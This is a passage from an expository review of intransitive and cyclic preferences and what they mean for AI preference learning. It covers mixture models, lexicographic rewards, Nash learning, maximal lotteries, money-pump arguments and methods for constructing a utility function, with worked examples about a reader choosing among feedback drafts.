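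Both versions also assume that the utilities of the two options vary independently. Even if the algorithm learned exactly how often the reader gives each draft each score, this assumption would make its predictions wrong. For A, the scores are 9 with probability 0.45, 3 with probability 0.35 and 6 with probability 0.20. If we draw scores independently and count ties as half, A beats B 53% of the time, B beats C 64% of the time and C beats A 31% of the time. Her actual figures are 65%, 80% and 55%. The cycle disappears because separate distributions don't record that B and C score well on kindness together, while A scores badly. The bell-curve version can never produce a majority cycle, since the option with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

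*Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) raises a related objection for tasks with several steps. In a two-step task, each step might score 1 on one criterion and 0 on the other, and a person might use the two criteria equally often. The whole task then scores either 2 or 0 if the same criterion favours both steps, but always 1 if different criteria favour them. Each step's scores have the same distribution in both cases, so the model cannot tell a divisive plan from a balanced one. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues accept that this is not a problem when a system only has to judge the risk of a single response.

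### Several complete utility functions

Their alternative is to learn a set of complete reward functions. The algorithm starts with random candidates and puts the recorded choices in a random order. It discards the candidates that are inconsistent with the first choice, then those inconsistent with the second, and so on, skipping any choice that would eliminate all the remaining candidates. It repeats this many times with new random orders, and the candidates left after each round, with small random changes, become the next set. When two choices conflict, the earlier one prevails, so different orders leave different candidates.

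If the data contained only the reader's three majority choices, and the candidates covered every ranking, the surviving candidates would match her three criteria exactly. Any two of those choices determine a ranking that contradicts the third. But her data would also include minority choices, so a round that began with B over A, then A over C, would select the ranking B, A, C, which she never uses.

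A mixture of Bradley–Terry models also estimates how often a person uses each utility function:

P(A over B) = π₁ · logistic(u₁(A) − u₁(B)) + π₂ · logistic(u₂(A) − u₂(B)) + …

Here π₁ is the share of choices that follow the first utility function, u₁, and the shares add up to 1. Each component is transitive, but the majority choices of the mixture can form a cycle.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, fitted such mixtures separately to the choices of seven language models. Asking one model the same questions repeatedly resembles an experiment on one person. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which American city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions.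 Each mixture had up to five components, and each component allowed for some answers chosen at random.

Chawla and colleagues checked whether the extra components were just fitting noise by repeatedly withholding a fifth of the pairs and predicting the choices within those pairs. In most cases, the mixture did at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model, with or without coin tosses. The gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

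The number of components varied widely. For the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B needed only one, while GPT-OSS 20B had an effective number of 3.86 and DeepSeek-R1 14B had 4.89. (The effective number counts low-weight components for less.) The highest figures are the least trustworthy, because when Chawla and colleagues tested their method on artificial data from known mixtures, it recovered up to four components well but did worse with five.

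Separate components can reflect confusion about facts rather than several criteria, as they did in the population task. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the nineteenth-largest American city, third in two components with a combined weight of 41%, but forty-first in the component with the most weight. If a person's choices split in this way, treating both rankings as part of what she values would be wrong.

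The human answers to the moral dilemmas in the study also split into components. One, with 59% of the weight, protects children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, protects law-abiding people of high status. However, the data pool the votes of many people, so the components may correspond to different groups of voters.

### Whether pairwise choices reveal the components

Even unlimited pairwise data may fit several different mixtures of rankings. Suppose someone chooses each of three drafts over each of the others exactly half the time. She might alternate between the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A. She might alternate between B, A, C and C, A, B. Or she might toss a coin every time. In the first case, B is always her second choice and looks like a natural compromise. In the second case, A is always her second choice and looks like the compromise instead. In the third, she has no rankings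 to reconcile.

The reader is an exception. Her percentages for the three preferences in her cycle add up to 200%, the most that any mixture of transitive rankings can produce, so every ranking she uses must agree with two of the three preferences. Only the rankings for accuracy, kindness and brevity do, and solving for their weights gives 45%, 35% and 20%. If the total were any lower, as it could easily be when estimated from a limited number of choices, other rankings could be in the mixture and the weights would be uncertain.

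The problem gets worse when the model allows more components and more ways of combining them. The economists Attila Ambrus and Kareen Rozen studied models that explain a person's choices by combining the utilities of several "selves". They showed that such models can fit nearly any choices if the number of selves is unlimited.

Suppose a model predicts that a person prefers whichever of two drafts ranks higher on a majority of criteria. If one criterion ranks four drafts A, B, C, D and another ranks them D, C, A, B, they agree that A is better than B and cancel out on every other pair. Two criteria can therefore set the preference for one pair without changing the others. Four drafts make six pairs, so twelve criteria are enough to reproduce any pattern of strict preferences among them, including any cycle. A good fit with many criteria is therefore no evidence that the person has those criteria.

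A mixture of fixed rankings is more restrictive because it must satisfy the triangle inequality. Even so, Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a mixture of several rankings from a single ranking whose errors are correlated across comparisons.

Richer data can help identify which rankings a person uses. If the person with 50% in every comparison ranked all three drafts at once, her answers would show her rankings directly. With more drafts, having her rank three at a time narrows down the possible mixtures of rankings but does not always leave only one. Repeating all the pairs within a short session gives similar information if she keeps to one criterion throughout.

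Another approach is to record the context of each choice. An annotation form could ask which criterion decided the choice, or note what the answer was for and how experienced the user was. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a designer who knows the objective behind each comparison can train a separate model for each objective and combine the models explicitly. They add that often nobody records the context, for example when annotators interpret the same instructions differently without realising it. People may also be mistaken about their reasons, so a stated criterion is better treated as further evidence than as fact.

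Even a perfect reconstruction would show only how often the reader uses each ranking, not how much it should count.

### Criteria in order of priority

Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, assume that the person has already set an order of priority. Their algorithm takes pairwise choices and learns a first reward function r₁, a second one r₂, and so on, along with a threshold for each. With the noise set to a standard level, the chance that x counts as clearly better than y on the first reward is

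1 / (1 + e^−(r₁(x) − r₁(y) − ε₁))

where ε₁ is the threshold. If neither option is clearly better, the comparison moves on to r₂. The model is a noisy version of the lexicographic semiorder that Tversky used to explain cycles.

Hüyük and colleagues give an example with both thresholds equal to 1. Option x has rewards of −0.6 and 2, y has 0 and 0, and z has 0.6 and −2. On the first reward, y is higher than x and z is higher than y, but each gap is only 0.6, which is below the threshold. On the second reward, x is higher than y and y is higher than z, each by 2. When x and z are compared, z is higher on the first reward by 1.2, which is above the threshold. If coin tosses settle the undecided cases, the person chooses x over y 53% of the time, y over z 53% of the time and z over x 56% of the time.

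They tested the algorithm on simulated preferences about cancer treatment. The simulated expert's first priority was to keep a patient's average white blood cell count at 5 or more, and the second was to keep the tumour small. After learning from 1,000 comparisons, the model with two ordered rewards correctly predicted 92.4% of new choices, compared with 89.1% for a model with a single reward. Because the simulation used the same kind of model as the algorithm, the result shows only that the algorithm can recover such priorities when they exist.

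Hüyük and colleagues also applied it to American records of liver transplants, comparing how urgently patients needed a transplant with how much longer they would live if they had one. They found that a difference in need of more than 65 days outweighed any difference in benefit. A single weighted sum could not represent this, because in such a sum a large enough benefit always makes up for less need. But the records reflect an allocation system and many clinicians, not the priorities of one person.

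Some objectives cannot be represented by a single reward function. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies an agent that acts over many steps and has several reward functions. An objective ranks all the agent's possible policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. The paper proves that a single reward function that depends only on the current situation and action can give the same ranking only if the objective amounts to a weighted sum of the original rewards. Except in trivial cases, this excludes ranking policies by lexical priority, by their worst score, or by how many targets they meet.

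Weights cannot reproduce lexical priority when policies can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. Suppose accuracy comes first, and we give it a thousand times the weight of kindness. If two policies differ by only a millionth of a point in average accuracy, a small difference in kindness can still outweigh it. A larger weight shrinks the accuracy differences that kindness can outweigh, but doesn't eliminate them. With a finite set of drafts, a large enough weight would work, which is why lexical priority gave the reader a utility function earlier.

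The theorem is about ranking all the policies. If only the top policy matters, Skalse and Abate show that a suitable reward exists for any policy that always takes the same action in the same situation. They consider the full ranking more relevant because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly.

Preferences can be consistent even when a single number can't represent them. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner about expected utility theory without its continuity condition. That condition implies that a small enough chance of a disaster can always be worth taking for some gain. Without it, a person's preferences are still complete and transitive, but her utility for each option becomes a list of numbers, which she compares in order of priority.

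### Models that score pairs

A model can also take two responses as input and directly estimate the chance that a person prefers one to the other. This allows cycles, but comparing every pair becomes expensive when there are many responses. The general preference model, which Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, avoids the expense by giving each response a short list of numbers. With two numbers per response, the score of x against y is

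x₁y₂ − x₂y₁

The logistic function turns this score into a probability. Swapping x and y reverses the score's sign, so the probabilities of the two choices add up to 100%.

Two numbers per draft are enough to reproduce the reader's choices, apart from rounding. If A is (1, 0), B is (0, 0.62) and C is (−2.24, −0.20), then A scores 0.62 against B, which gives 65%. B scores 1.39 against C, which gives 80%, and C scores 0.20 against A, which gives 55%. A Bradley–Terry model was off by 17 percentage points on each pair.

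The two-number version cannot represent a fourth draft that beats the other three while those three still form a cycle. If we plot each draft's two numbers as an arrow from the origin, a draft beats every other draft whose arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own. The other three arrows must therefore all lie in the half-turn anticlockwise from the fourth. Drafts whose arrows lie within the same half-turn are always ordered transitively, so these three cannot form a cycle. Longer lists of numbers can represent this case, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed length, some cycle exists for which the model cannot represent a response that beats every member.

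Their solution is to add the two kinds of score:

score of x against y = (r(x) − r(y)) + cyclic score of x against y

The reward r can score the fourth draft above the others, while the cyclic part represents the conflict among those others. The Hodge decomposition similarly split the reader's win margins into scores and cycles, but here a language model learns both parts and can apply them to new responses.

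Huang and colleagues trained each type of model on about 80,000 comparisons and tested it on RewardBench 2, where the task is mostly to pick the best of four responses. The table gives average accuracy for models built on each of two language models. Where a model had two possible list lengths, the table uses the better one.

| Preference model | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
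| General preference model | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| Reward plus cyclic part | 57.6% | 71.0% |

The gain over Bradley–Terry was 1.7 percentage points for the smaller model and 0.9 for the larger one. Changes to the design had effects of similar size. For example, removing a limit on arrow length raised the larger model's accuracy from 70.7% to 71.3% when it used a longer list.

A better result on this test is also weak evidence that the model has captured cycles, because a single accurate score would be enough to pick the best response. The two parts are not fully separated either. In theory, the numbers in the cyclic part should average zero across responses, but in one trained model the averages were 0.13 and −0.51. Huang and colleagues say that the cyclic part may therefore have picked up some of the transitive preferences, so its size does not measure how cyclic people's preferences are.

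They found larger differences after using the preference models to train a language model. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the language model trained with their method won 46.8% of comparisons, against 40.9% for the one trained with a Bradley–Terry model. But their method also changed the training procedure, emphasising the transitive part early on, and an AI system judged the responses.

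### A policy that no other policy beats

When preferences are cyclic, no response is best, so a learner needs another target. Nash learning from human feedback, introduced by Rémi Munos and colleagues, treats the problem as a game between two policies, each of which assigns probabilities to possible responses. It first trains a model of pairwise preferences, then looks for a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent. As in RLHF, a penalty limits how far either policy drifts from the original language model.

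Without the penalty, the solution is a maximal lottery, a random choice among options that no other option beats on average in pairwise comparison. To find the reader's, let a, b and c be the probabilities of giving her A, B and C. Her win margins are 0.30 for A over B, 0.60 for B over C and 0.10 for C over A. The lottery must not lose on average to any of the three drafts:

- against A: 0.10c − 0.30b ≥ 0, so c is at least 3b;
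- against B: 0.30a − 0.60c ≥ 0, so a is at least 2c;
- against C: 0.60b − 0.10a ≥ 0, so a is at most 6b.

Together, the first two conditions require a ≥ 6b, and the third requires a ≤ 6b. So a = 6b and c = 3b, and since the probabilities add up to 1, the lottery gives A 60% of the time, B 10% and C 30%. This lottery ties with every draft. B gets the smallest share, although the Bradley–Terry model put it first.

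Each draft's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. If C beat A by more, B's share would rise, because B beats C.

The maximal lottery avoids two problems with the fitted utilities. It uses the percentage for each pair separately, so asking some questions more often does not change it. Adding D, the slightly worse copy of A, does not change it either, because the original lottery beats D comfortably. D gets no share, and the others keep theirs.

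*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* describes Nash learning as more pessimistic than reward-based methods, because Nash learning optimises against the worst possible opponent. The paper proposes a method that starts with any response and repeatedly replaces it at random, favouring responses that the person prefers to the current one. In the long run, each response appears a fixed share of the time. The paper proves that this method, Nash learning and RLHF give similar results when the preferences are nearly transitive.

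The table compares several ways of choosing a draft for the reader. The RLHF and Markov chain rows apply when the original model produces each draft equally often. The last column shows how often each method's choice would beat the single draft that does best against it, counting identical drafts as half a win.

| Method | A | B | C | Worst win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with a very weak penalty | 0% | 100% | 0% | 35% |
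| RLHF with penalty strength 1 | 37% | 40% | 23% | 45% |
| Markov chain | 39% | 36% | 25% | 46% |
| Favourite of a criterion drawn at random | 45% | 35% | 20% | 46% |
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 45% |
| Maximal lottery | 60% | 10% | 30% | 50% |

### Arrow's conditions without transitivity

Deciding by a majority of criteria met all of Arrow's conditions earlier, but it did not always produce a ranking, and in the reader's case every draft was beaten by another. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, solve the problem of having no unbeaten option by treating every lottery over the options as an option too. They no longer require overall preferences to be transitive or even free of cycles. They require preferences to be continuous, so that tiny changes in the probabilities do not reverse them, and convex, so that if two lotteries are both better than a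 third, any mixture of the two is also better than the third. They also add a technical symmetry condition. Such preferences always have at least one unbeaten lottery, even when they contain cycles.

Arrow's impossibility then no longer holds, but only a single family of rules is possible. Brandl and Brandt prove that, with at least five options and criteria that can rank them in any way, a rule satisfies Independence and a strong form of the Pareto condition only if it adds up the criteria's pairwise preferences with fixed positive weights. If all the criteria must count equally, the only such rule follows the majority in every comparison between two options. When the criteria disagree as in the Condorcet paradox, this rule gives each of the three options a probability of one third.

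The reader's criteria have different weights. If these are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, the weighted sum of her preferences under each criterion equals her win margins. For A over B, for example, the sum is 0.45 − 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.30. This rule therefore recommends the maximal lottery of 60%, 10% and 30% when each criterion is weighted by how often she uses it.

The theorem has another drawback besides the cycles in the overall preferences. Each criterion must rank one lottery above another if it is more likely to produce the better option. How much better that option is makes no difference, so a factual slip and a dangerous error would count the same whenever they led to the same ranking of two drafts.

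Even preferences based on a single criterion can then be cyclic over lotteries. Suppose four drafts are A, B, C and D, from most to least accurate. On accuracy alone, C for certain is preferred to a lottery with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of D, because C is better 60% of the time. That lottery is preferred to one with a 60% chance of B and a 40% chance of D, because it gives the better draft 40% of the time and the worse draft 36% of the time. But the lottery between B and D is preferred to C for certain, because B comes up 60% of the time. Brandl and Brandt accept such cycles and argue that transitivity is not necessary for rational choice. That is a separate question from whether a conflicted person should leave her conflict unresolved in this way.

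### Whether a mixed answer serves one person

Brandl and Brandt note that a mixture can divide up something like time or money, without involving chance. In their main example, a parliament splits a budget among four departments by combining three proposals, two weighted at one sixth each and the other at two thirds. A person torn between holidays could divide her free weeks in a similar way. If the reader asks for feedback on many essays, she might also be happy with a mixture that gives her accurate feedback most often and short or kind feedback at other times.

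The case is weaker when she needs one answer, because for each draft she might receive, there is another that she usually prefers. The lottery gives her C 30% of the time, although she would choose B over C 80% of the time. Brandl and Brandt argue that someone with cyclic preferences who could choose her favourite mixture would have no reason to exchange it later. This holds before the draw, but once she has a particular draft, she again has a reason to swap.

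Randomising also gains her little here. Draft A would win at least 45% of comparisons against any other draft, and the lottery raises this minimum to 50%. A higher minimum matters most when an opponent can exploit a predictable choice, as a rival company might by offering C to everyone who receives A. A person asking for feedback usually has no such opponent. An assistant could instead show her two drafts, or ask whether she cares more about accuracy or kindness this time.

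The argument for randomness is stronger when the system cannot ask and does not know which criterion applies, because a system that always gave A would never give her the best draft when she cares about kindness. Even then, randomness helps only if she values variety for its own sake. Drawing a criterion at random would give her the draft she wants at that moment 0.45² + 0.35² + 0.20² = 36.5% of the time, compared with 45% for always giving A.

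### Pooled choices and individual choices

Pooled data can contain a cycle even if no annotator has cyclic preferences, as the Condorcet paradox shows. Pooling can also hide cycles that annotators do have. If half the annotators have a cycle and the other half have the opposite cycle, the pooled percentages are all 50%.

Huang and colleagues report improvements on general datasets of comparisons, but they did not analyze individual annotators. Their results are evidence that a more flexible model can predict such comparisons slightly better, but not that one is needed to describe any one person's preferences. The tests of distributional preference learning and ordered rewards did not study individual people either. Only the mixtures that Chawla and colleagues fitted describe repeated choices by a single chooser, which was a language model rather than a person.

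A direct test would need one person to compare the same responses many times. Researchers could fit a single utility, a mixture and a model of pairs to some of that person's choices, then see which best predicted the rest. They would have to withhold whole pairs, as Chawla and colleagues did, because a flexible model can reproduce the choice percentages for pairs it was trained on. As many repetitions as Tversky used would be enough to begin.

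## Whether a conflicted person has one utility to be learned

Suppose a researcher ran that test on the reader with three drafts and confirmed that, over hundreds of comparisons, she mostly chose A over B, B over C and C over A. An AI system acting on her behalf would still have to decide how to interpret this cycle. It could be a mistake that she would correct if she noticed it, or a reasonable response to several criteria. It could also come from a conflict she has never settled, which leaves her preferences incomplete. Or she may have no single utility function yet, but someone could construct one from the preferences she does have.

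### Cycles as mistakes

The best-known argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump. Suppose a dealer lets the reader hold one draft at a time, and she starts with A. She prefers C to A, so she pays ten cents to swap. She prefers B to C, so she pays another ten cents, and she prefers A to B, so she pays ten cents more. She now has the draft she started with and is 30 cents poorer.

*Money-Pump Arguments* turns this story into an argument with four main premises:

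1. Anyone who prefers one option to another would pay some small amount to get it.
2. A person with cyclic preferences could therefore face a series of offers, all known to her in advance, that lead her to pay for something she could have kept for free.
3. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
4. If certain preferences would force a person to act irrationally in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, however unlikely that one is.

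One objection is that the reader can foresee the trades. She knows that once she has B, she will pay to get A back, so accepting B would leave her with A and 30 cents less. She would rather stop at C, having paid only ten cents for a draft she prefers to the one she started with.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, answer with a different series of offers. The reader again starts with A, and accepting any offer ends the series:

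- First, she can pay ten cents to keep A.
- If she declines, she can swap A for B at no cost.
- If she declines again, she can swap A for C at no cost.

If she declines all three offers, she keeps A for free. But she reasons backwards from the last one, which she would accept because she prefers C to A. The second offer is then a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A with ten cents less. She pays if she prefers A to B by more than ten cents' worth, so this time her foresight causes the loss. A longer series could cost her more than a million dollars if she would always pay one more cent for the draft she prefers.

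She might still escape by deciding at the start to decline every offer and sticking to that plan. *Money-Pump Arguments* rejects this because it assumes that a choice should depend only on what the person can still get, not on earlier plans. When the third offer comes, sticking to the plan means keeping A even though she prefers C. Rabinowicz, who found the first money pump that works against people with foresight, accepts that they can be exploited but doubts that this makes them irrational.

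The argument also assumes that the reader's preferences stay fixed. If she ignores the small fees and picks a criterion separately for each of the dealer's original offers, she completes the circuit 29% of the time, but she never completes it if she keeps one criterion throughout. A person can therefore have cyclic majority choices without being easy to exploit.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't establish which preference she should drop. Reversing any one of the three preferences removes the cycle, but each reversal gives her a ranking that matches a different criterion. Telling her to be consistent therefore rules out none of the three drafts.

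Defenders of the argument can reply that she should decide for herself once she sees the problem. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested what people do in this situation in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They showed 110 people, mostly students, abstract rules for choosing between lotteries and asked whether they wanted each rule to choose for them. 83% wanted transitivity, and only 11% wanted its opposite, which would pick C over A for someone who had chosen A over B and B over C. The participants then chose between lotteries themselves, and 43% of those who had selected transitivity broke it at least once. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them each conflict and let them change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

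| Response | Conflicts with transitivity (41) | Conflicts with its opposite (22) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed choices to fit the rule | 66% | 0% |
| Dropped the rule | 5% | 50% |
| Left the conflict as it was | 17% | 23% |
| Did both, or changed choices but still broke the rule | 12% | 27% |

Nobody changed their choices to fit the opposite of transitivity, so people were not simply obeying whatever rule they had selected. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the experiment's six rules separately and found that people treated violations as mistakes for only two of them. One was transitivity, and the other was that someone who picks an option from three should still pick it when one of the other two is removed. Their new experiment, with 451 people, tested only the second rule, so the result for transitivity still rests on 41 conflicts.

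*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) modified the original experiment and got a different result. About a quarter of participants broke a rule in a clearly interpretable way, and nearly 70% of these cases were intentional. The 70% figure combines transitivity with three other rules, so it does not directly contradict the earlier figure.

On balance, the evidence suggests that many people want to avoid cycles among lotteries, but it doesn't show that they had a ranking all along. Someone who changes a choice to remove a cycle may be correcting a mistake or making up her mind for the first time. Nielsen and Rehbeck did not analyse how the revised choices differed from the originals. Choosing between money lotteries also involves fewer kinds of value than choosing between an accurate draft and a kind one.

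### Cycles as a reasonable response to several criteria

Nurmi, in *Institution Design and the Preference Ranking Assumption*, argues that rational people can have cyclic preferences. Nurmi assumes that a person can have a good reason for each preference, such as that one option is better on most of her criteria, and that the reason may differ from one pair to the next. Nurmi also assumes that rationality requires her to act on her preference in each pair, but doesn't require her reasons for different pairs to add up to a ranking. Nurmi's example compares three universities by publications, teaching and outside impact, and has the same profile as the reader's drafts. Nurmi cites May and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, who published *The Irrationality of Transitivity in Social Choice* in 1970, as earlier sources for the idea.

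*Money-Pump Arguments* describes someone who can't taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar in coffee, or between two and three, so in those comparisons they choose less sugar for their health. But they can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefer three. These preferences form a cycle, even though each choice makes sense by itself.

The case for tolerating cycles gets stronger as the number of criteria grows. With ten criteria and ten options, each option in a cycle can be better than the next on nine of the ten criteria. Any ranking must then put some option above another that is better on nine criteria. A person might reasonably think this is worse than having a cycle. Nurmi accepts that transitivity is plausible in simpler cases, such as preferences between sums of money.

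One reply is that apparent cycles come from describing the options too coarsely. In another example from *Money-Pump Arguments*, a person prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home. They feel like a coward if they stay at home instead of mountaineering, but not if they stay at home instead of visiting Rome. "Home" therefore stands for two different options, and separating them removes the cycle. This doesn't obviously help with the drafts, because draft A is the same text whichever draft she compares it with.

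A more serious objection is that these preferences give no guidance when all three drafts are available, since she prefers another draft to each of them. Nurmi responds with methods for ranking players in tournaments. One excludes an option if some other option beats both it and everything it beats, but this excludes none of the three drafts. Another, which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published in 1929 for chess tournaments, is the Bradley–Terry model in a different notation, so it puts B first, as a reward model does. Someone can therefore consider her cycle reasonable and still summarise it with a single score, but the score then only approximates her preferences, and there is no true utility function behind it.

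### Conflict as a gap in preferences

The philosopher Isaac Levi gives a different account in *Conflict and Social Agency*. People often have to choose before they have settled a conflict between their values. Sometimes they have no good grounds for settling it, and they can then rationally leave it unsettled. A person can therefore choose one option over another without preferring it all things considered.

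Levi discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man torn between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. Sartre treated the decision as resolving the conflict. Levi thinks the young man could join the Free French and still see the conflict as unresolved.

Levi's more detailed example, from the economist Maurice Allais, shows how such choices can mislead an observer. An urn contains 1 red, 89 white and 10 blue balls. A person faces two separate choices:

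| Choice | Option | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 1 | Risky | $0 | $1 million | $5 million |
| 2 | Moderate | $1 million | $0 | $1 million |
| 2 | Bold | $0 | $0 | $5 million |

Allais reported that prudent people most often choose the safe option in the first choice and the bold one in the second. No utility function can explain both as strict preferences. Within each choice, a white ball pays the same whichever option the person picks, so only the red and blue balls matter, and each option's payoffs for those are the same in both choices. In both, the first option has the higher expected utility only if going from nothing to $1 million is worth more than ten times as much as going from $1 million to $5 million.

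Levi suggests that the person may be undecided about whether it is. They then need some other way to choose, such as comparing the worst outcomes. This favours the safe option in the first choice. In the second, the worst outcomes are equal, so they compare the next worst, which favours the bold option. Their choices are inconsistent only if we read each one as a considered preference.

Similarly, if the reader can't decide between accuracy and kindness, she might pick whichever draft is quicker to check, and a value learner would infer that she cares about brevity.

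Nurmi also uses Ostrogorski's paradox to argue for incomplete preferences. A person has to choose between two job applicants, X and Y, with help from three advisers. The table shows which applicant each adviser considers better in each respect.

| | Research | Teaching | Fundraising | Majority of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser 1 | X | Y | X | X |
| Adviser 2 | X | X | Y | X |
| Adviser 3 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
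| Majority of the column | X | Y | Y | |

Two of the three advisers favour X overall, but Y is better in two of the three respects. Nurmi concludes that the person prefers neither applicant. This argument is less convincing than Levi's, because someone who counts all nine judgements equally gets five for Y and four for X. But it shows that two sensible ways of combining the same judgements can favour different options even when there are only two.

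*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that there may be no common scale for those values. On this view, learning a reward function is suitable only for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off. For other tasks, the paper suggests giving each option a range or list of utilities, or learning a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked.

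Critics reply that incomplete preferences also expose a person to exploitation. Suppose the reader can't rank A and B, and still can't if A comes with a ten-cent charge. She might swap A for B, then pay the ten cents to swap back, which would leave her with A again and ten cents less. *Money-Pump Arguments* acknowledges that she doesn't have to make the second swap, so a dealer could not rely on it, but still considers it a problem that she might.

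She can avoid the loss by never accepting an option worse than one she has already given up. But her choice then depends on her past, since someone given B at the start would face the same two options and could take either. That conflicts with the assumption that only the remaining options matter, which the money-pump argument also uses to rule out sticking to a plan. Remembering what one has given up seems sensible, though, so the conflict looks like a reason to doubt the assumption.

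### Building a utility function

In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong accepts that human preferences are contradictory, changeable and underdefined, but still proposes to build a utility function from them. The proposal follows from his work with Mindermann, which showed that behaviour alone cannot reveal what a person wants. Learning preferences therefore requires assumptions, and he wants to state them explicitly.

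His argument can be put in four premises:

1. People make clear judgements within small mental models of the world. For example, someone going to the cinema would prefer to bring a friend, whatever is happening elsewhere. Armstrong calls these partial preferences.
2. People also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences and how to combine them.
3. Where meta-preferences don't settle a conflict, default rules can.
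4. A utility function built this way is good enough if it respects the person's preferences as far as possible and avoids disasters.

By default, Armstrong would add up a person's preferences about the world, because he thinks few of them are exact opposites. For preferences about oneself, such as wanting to believe only the truth, he would use a smoother method that avoids losing too much on any one of them. The person's meta-preferences can override either default.

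On the reader's scores, A wins with equal weights, B wins if kindness counts slightly more, and C wins if the weight on brevity rises by more than a third. A meta-preference could settle the matter. If she says that length shouldn't affect her judgement of feedback on an important essay, only accuracy and kindness remain, and B wins with 15 points to A's 12 and C's 8. If she has no such view, the default weights determine the winner.

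The main objection is that the result is then chosen rather than discovered. Armstrong largely accepts this, saying that no single method of synthesis is right and that any method involves many choices, partly because people's meta-preferences also conflict. But he says small changes to the method should not lead to disastrous results, and he wants the result to stay close to the person's original preferences. He is wary of methods that require only that the final values be self-consistent, because a person could drift far from her original values before reaching such a set.

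This test makes the objection less worrying when the options are all acceptable, since the reader gets useful feedback whether she receives A or B. But it gives no reason to call either result her true utility, and an assistant that did so would be presenting its designers' default weights as her values. A constructed utility function probably contains both the person's values and the designers' defaults. The person's preferences determine the answer when every sensible method agrees on it, but someone has to choose when the methods disagree.

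### Keeping only what the choices support

Two procedures from welfare economics are meant to separate those parts. Adding a fourth draft, D, which every criterion ranks last, can illustrate both.

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) says that a person unambiguously chooses x over y if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever other options are present and however they are presented. The resulting relation can't contain a cycle. If it did, a person offered all the options in the cycle could not choose any of them, because each would be ruled out by another.

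The reader sometimes chooses each of A, B and C over each of the others, so the procedure doesn't rank the three against one another. She never chooses D when another draft is available, so the procedure ranks A, B and C above D.

An analyst might instead treat her most frequent choice from each set as her only choice. Offered all the drafts at once, she picks A most often (45% of the time, when she goes by accuracy). That choice contradicts her preference for C over A, because C was also available. It doesn't contradict A over B or B over C, so those two preferences remain and A is the only unbeaten draft. Her choices among three or more drafts provide the information that breaks the cycle, and pairwise comparisons don't record them.

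Hiroki Nishimura's procedure, from *The Transitive Core* (2018), needs only preferences between pairs. It ranks x at least as high as y if two conditions hold for every option z:

- if z is at least as good as x, then z is at least as good as y;
- if y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

To rank above y, x must do at least as well as y against every option. Under the reader's majority choices, A doesn't rank above B, because C beats A but not B. Likewise, B doesn't rank above C, because A beats B but not C, and C doesn't rank above A, because B beats C but not A. All three rank above D.

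| Procedure | Preferences that survive |
|---|---|
| Bernheim and Rangel, using every choice | A, B and C over D |
| Bernheim and Rangel, using her most frequent choices | A, B and C over D; A over B; B over C |
| Nishimura, using majority choices between pairs | A, B and C over D |

The transitive core recovers almost nothing when her criteria conflict, but it can recover a complete ranking when her preferences are intransitive only because she misses small differences. Suppose she is judging only clarity and cannot tell A from B or B from C, but can see that A is clearer than C. Her indifference is intransitive, but the core still ranks A above B, because she finds A clearer than C but cannot tell B from C. It ranks B above C, because she cannot tell B from A but finds C less clear than A.

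Ruling out D is useful but easy, and both procedures may fail to settle the choice the reader needs help with. Bernheim and Rangel's rule is also sensitive to mistakes, since choosing D once by accident would stop the other drafts in that comparison from ranking above it. Bernheim and Rangel let an analyst exclude choices when there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood the options. The analyst must then decide again what counts as a mistake, although that question now affects fewer comparisons.

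### From impossibility theorems to the design of AI

Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should not have a utility function in the strict sense. The argument relies mainly on population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. Many people care about total wellbeing, average wellbeing and avoiding suffering. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no ranking of populations can satisfy all of several principles that reflect these concerns. One of these principles is that no number of lives barely worth living is better than a population of very happy people. Following all the principles leads to a cycle.

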